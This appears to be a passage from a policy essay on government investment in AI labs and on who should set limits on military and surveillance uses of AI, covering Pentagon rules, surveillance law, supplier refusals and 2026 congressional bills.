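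These funds have few votes to use. A US government committee reviews foreign investments in sensitive technology, so a foreign state has good reason to keep its stake small and passive. A fund's real leverage is the next investment. In November, a group of Emirati investors that includes MGX was expected to be the largest backer of OpenAI's new funding round, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*. OpenAI had first sought up to $30 billion and had cut that to at most $20 billion. Even the whole round would buy only a small part of the company:

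$20 billion ÷ $1.25 trillion = 1.6%.

But a lab that is struggling to raise as much as it wanted will listen to an investor that has promised billions. Suppose the investor is a state fund, and its government's intelligence service asks for an exception to the lab's surveillance rules. Anthropic says it considers democratic oversight before granting exceptions, which should count heavily against an absolute monarchy, but management would know that a refusal might affect the next funding round. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has made such a request, though the people involved would have strong reasons to keep it quiet.

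The French state is both an investor in Mistral and a military customer of the lab, which looks like the combination that critics of public stakes fear. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, was among Mistral's first backers in 2023 and invested again in 2025. The armed forces use Mistral's models under a framework agreement with their ministry. We can learn very little from this case about whether ownership weakens limits, because Mistral already leaves military use to the ministries that buy its models, French or foreign, and the French state had no limit to remove.

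France probably gains more from having a domestic supplier than from Bpifrance's votes. OpenAI or the US government could cut off a French ministry that depended on ChatGPT. Public money helps Mistral remain an alternative, although France can also block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies by law, without owning shares in them.

### The case for public stakes, and the case against

Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on the work of millions of people, who should therefore share in the wealth. His office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

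The labs might not supply that cash. They spend most of what they earn, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". The fund could sell shares instead. If it started with half of each company and sold 5% of its holding every year, after ten years it would have:

50% × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30%.

The fund would then be paying households by giving up the votes that are supposed to let the public control AI.

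Sanders also argues on democratic grounds that the public should be able to slow AI down and that a few billionaires shouldn't decide its future. This has some force for Anthropic, where seven founders hold a majority of the general vote and nobody outside the company elected them. His commission would include specialists in privacy and AI safety, with no more than four members from one party. It might even defend a ban on mass surveillance against the Department of War. But the president would nominate its members, though only from a list supplied by Congress, and its duty to promote "public safety" could support arguments for or against surveillance.

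Opponents worry about nationalisation, favouritism and slower innovation. The greatest danger to limits on military use is probably that a lab would come to depend on its government shareholder. One industry source told the Washington Examiner, "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you". A lab that expects the government to rescue it has more to lose by turning down a Pentagon contract. It might drop a limit before any official asked it to, without the government using its votes as a shareholder.

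The government could share AI's profits without taking on most of these conflicts. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to OpenAI's offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax on profits would give the Treasury some interest in the industry's success, but no director, veto or vote at any lab. If Congress preferred shares, it could make them non-voting and give them to a fund that the Department of War and the Commerce Department did not control. Households would receive the same share of the gains, and the government would gain no votes or board seat to use in pressuring a lab over its limits.

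## Who should set the limits?

A government that buys AI models for its armed forces can claim the right to decide how the models are used, whether or not it owns part of the lab. Lawfare reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, relied on that claim when he called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Anthropic relied on a supplier's freedom to refuse work it thinks is wrong. Several senators and legal scholars want Congress to write the limits, because officials and companies can each change their own limits at will.

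The argument would matter less if the law already settled what the Pentagon may do with AI. It settles only part of it.

### The rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but their designers must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most of them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent.

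Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. One exemption covers systems that defend an occupied base against a sudden or overwhelming attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. Michael's example of a laser shooting down hundreds of drones over a base at night would probably qualify. The department's own rules were already permissive in that scenario, which helps explain why a supplier's ban irritated him so much.

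The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined. The department has defended the vagueness by arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable, since a missile interceptor over the sea needs less supervision than a drone hunting people in a city. But an opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026) criticizes leaving agencies and companies to interpret the rules themselves, and such a flexible word gives them very little to enforce.

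The department can also rewrite the directive. Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, the Arms Control Association notes. Congress has so far mostly asked for information. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 lets Congress see more of how the department uses autonomous weapons, including the department's legal analysis, according to a summary in Lawfare. The same act calls for a standard way to assess the department's AI models and for the department to write its own guidelines on buying future ones, the Institute for Law & AI reports.

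### Surveillance, and data that anyone can buy

The rules on surveillance are older and stricter, and much of their force comes from statute. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government generally needs an order from a special court before it can wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. A 2008 amendment let agencies target foreigners abroad without individual orders, even when those foreigners were communicating with Americans. Executive Order 12333 governs much of the collection that FISA doesn't cover. It allows intelligence agencies to collect only certain categories of information about Americans, under procedures that the attorney general approves.

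One of those categories is publicly available information, which under the department's 2016 manual on intelligence activities includes anything the public can get by subscription or purchase, so a commercial file of phone locations can qualify. A 1986 privacy law stops a phone company from voluntarily giving its customers' records to the government, but it generally doesn't stop a data broker from selling similar records that it got from an app. An agency can therefore buy information that it would need legal process to demand.

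These rules mostly control how the government obtains information. They put far fewer conditions on what it does with information it already holds, partly because analysis used to be expensive. If an analyst needed half an hour to work out where one phone's owner lived, worked and worshipped, a file of a million phones would take:

1,000,000 × 0.5 hours = 500,000 hours, or 250 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

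No agency would spend that much time on people it had no reason to suspect, but a model could probably do the work in days and repeat it every month. The agency would then have a profile of everyone in the file after one lawful purchase, without intercepting any communications.

Section 6602 of the 2026 act already requires intelligence agencies to track the "lawfulness" of their AI systems. That doesn't help here, because the profiles can be built legally.

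### Leaving the decision to elected governments

Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a secretary of war and cut his budget, and a court-martial can try an officer who breaks the laws of war, but none of them can dismiss Anthropic's founders. A critic in Small Wars Journal objects that when contracts set the rules, one company's directors or founder end up deciding how a country may use AI in war. Michael said he would not let any one company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Arthur Mensch of Mistral, an AI supplier, holds much the same view.

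This is a strong argument when the public knows what its government is doing. If a president openly orders an unpopular surveillance programme, defends it as necessary and wins the next election, it is hard to see why a software company should have the last word.

Secret programmes are a harder case, as the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows. A special court approved it in secret from 2006, based on the government's reading of a 2001 law. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the details in 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress voted to end it the following month. Elected officials were in charge throughout, but voters knew almost nothing about the programme and so could not hold them responsible for it. For nine years the government's lawyers and a secret court decided what counted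 as lawful, so a supplier bound to allow all lawful uses would have had little ground for refusing to help.

The democratic process did work once the facts were public. Congress could stop the programme for every agency and supplier, which no company could have done by refusing a contract. So the case for elected control is weakest while a programme is secret, and much of the Pentagon's AI work is classified.

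### Letting suppliers refuse

Companies turn down lawful government business fairly often. Pfizer, for example, has restricted sales of its drugs for executions since 2016, although many American states have the death penalty. Few people would say that Pfizer had taken control of criminal justice. The states could still look for other suppliers and methods, and some did.

An AI lab can also argue that it knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. In a careful version of this argument, Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) says that a company's safeguards can't replace a state's legal review of new weapons, but can add a precaution because the company builds them in before anyone uses the system. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to conduct this review. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons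 under its own policies.

But a supplier can set bad limits. In 2022, Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Whatever one thinks of the attack, a businessman who held no public office was making a decision about a war. An AI lab could likewise refuse to help defend an ally its owner disliked, or forbid an agency to use its model to investigate the lab.

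Limits can also be too weak. *Opinio Juris* argues that the dispute over Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons set too low a standard. It cites a decade of research suggesting that people lose moral agency as they become more embedded in automated systems. A company that advertises a weak limit might give the public too much confidence in it.

A government that buys from several AI labs can do anything that at least one of them permits. If one lab refuses missile defence and another refuses surveillance, a government that buys from both can still do both. Adding a supplier can widen the range of permitted uses but not narrow it. Competition is supposed to protect the government from a supplier with bad limits, but it lets the government avoid good limits just as easily. The most permissive lab with an adequate model therefore sets the effective limit on each use.

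This is roughly what happened in 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, having several suppliers did not prevent any use the department wanted. Anthropic's refusal did have an effect through publicity, which gave senators a reason to write bills.

How far a company can dictate policy depends largely on how easily the customer can switch suppliers. Michael's complaint that one company could do so was much stronger in February, when the department still relied on Claude for classified work, than in the autumn, when it had replacements.

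### Having Congress write the limits

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein says he thinks both sides of the dispute were claiming a decision that belonged to neither. He called the threat against Anthropic extreme but saw a deeper problem in rules made through "ad hoc haggling". *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), by Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also calls for Congress to get involved. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, another think tank, urged Congress to put safeguards in the annual defence bill.

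A contract can expire with the administration that signed it. A critique published by the Council on Foreign Relations described the negotiations as having "no democratic input and no durability beyond the next change in political winds". In Lawfare, Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". A statute would bind every supplier and administration until Congress changed it, and members would have to vote on it in public. It could also cover models that a lab has already handed over and can no longer monitor.

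Michael's own argument also implies that Congress should set the limits, since he objected to limits beyond those Congress had passed, but Congress had passed very few. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prohibit an AI-enabled weapon from choosing and killing a person without real human control. At a hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin told Pentagon officials, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," and blamed Congress rather than them, according to a report carried by Newswav.

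The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, a statute banning both would barely restrict it. But the government's definition of mass surveillance might not include analysing a million purchased phone records.

### What Congress has proposed since February 2026

Senator Adam Schiff was drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance by 11 March, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). He saw the defence authorisation act as a possible way to enact them, because Congress passes one every year. Other Democrats had the same idea, and most of the proposals ended up competing for inclusion in that bill.

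| Proposal | Weapons and targeting | Surveillance | Nuclear weapons | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, March | No lethal use without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | No AI spying on people in the US without a legal basis | No launch or detonation by AI | Slotkin expected it to enter the Senate defence bill |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, 2 June | Bars most fully autonomous weapons | Restricts domestic surveillance | No use of AI for launch or targeting | Introduced without co-sponsors; parts planned as amendments |
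| Coons and Reed's bill, 8 June | Human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | Less specific than rival bills | No AI decision to launch | Became the main basis of the Senate committee's text |
| House committee's draft | New guidelines for AI that supports planning and targeting | Not part of these guidelines | Not part of these guidelines | Went into the House's draft defence bill |

Slotkin's bill is more modest than its name suggests. Its weapons rule repeats the directive's undefined phrase and adds supervision. According to Responsible Statecraft, its surveillance rule allows AI to monitor people in the United States if there is a legal reason. The government considers it lawful to analyse purchased data, so the bill might not close the gap. González, a critic quoted in the magazine, said it was misleading to suggest that such legislation would "prohibit" the military's use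 of AI. Slotkin seems to have wanted a bill that could pass. She told NOTUS, in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, that the limits should be "reasonable and not overly dictatorial".

Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is tougher but had less support. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that no other lawmaker had joined it when she announced it. MeriTalk reports that Gillibrand's bill would also require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. It describes another bill that would protect whistleblowers and bar the department from acquiring personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. The restrictions would still apply when the department helps other agencies, which would make it harder for one agency to have another run a forbidden task. But the data ban relies on existing privacy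 protections, so it wouldn't add any for data that the government can lawfully buy.

The drafters also disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. Of two bills before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697 covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, while S. 4656 covers those that can "select and engage" them. If a pilot fires a missile at a chosen aircraft and the missile then steers itself, it engages the target without further help but does not select it. Going by those phrases alone, S. 4697 would cover the missile and S. 4656 would not. Armed forces have used such missiles for decades, so a bill that uses "or" would need exceptions to avoid regulating much of the existing arsenal.

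The Senate Armed Services Committee's June text does much more than repeat the directive. The Arms Control Association reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and that the system would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The text would write the existing weapons reviews into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee wrote these rules assuming that the armed forces would have many more autonomous weapons.

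Under these rules, a commander could probably still send a drone into a ten-kilometre square to find and destroy radar vehicles. But somebody would need a way to watch the drone and call it off, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming its radio. The records could help investigators after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, if the rules covered the software that ranked the targets. Enforcement might be weaker than the text, because the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons worked in realistic conditions, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

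*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, that also includes the idea of "ultimate human responsibility." Responsibility is not quite the same as control, because a law can make a commander answer for a drone's mistake even if nobody could have stopped it.

The House draft dealt more directly with software such as Maven. It would require guidelines for AI that influences "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. (Weaponeering means choosing the weapon for a target.) A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover these uses. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines and could make them as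 loose as its current ones.

The House passed its bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a compromise on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced the compromise without listing which of the committee's June rules on AI remained. Several sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concern autonomy or AI. They include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. None of those three limits surveillance. The negotiators also left out limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

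### When Congress stays silent

Even if the compromise keeps every rule from June, the department and its suppliers will have spent most of 2026 without them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, when Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic on 27 February, Congress had contributed little beyond a letter from four senators asking both sides to keep talking.

Michael treated the absence of a law as permission, while Amodei saw it as a sign that the law had not caught up. Either can be right, since Congress may leave a practice alone because most members support it, or because they can't agree or haven't heard of it. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain personal data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters of the purchases could argue that Congress had considered a ban and not enacted it, and opponents could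 argue that the only chamber to vote had approved the ban.

Until Congress sets limits, letting suppliers refuse seems better than forcing them to permit every lawful use, provided that the government can buy elsewhere. If a supplier refuses wrongly, the government loses time and money, but a misguided surveillance programme is harder to undo, and the people it harms may never find out. Compelling a lab might be justified if it alone has a model good enough for an urgent task, such as stopping a missile attack, because the lab would otherwise decide what the country could do. But the authority should come from a new vote in Congress, not from a secretary of war's reading of a 1950 law about filling orders.
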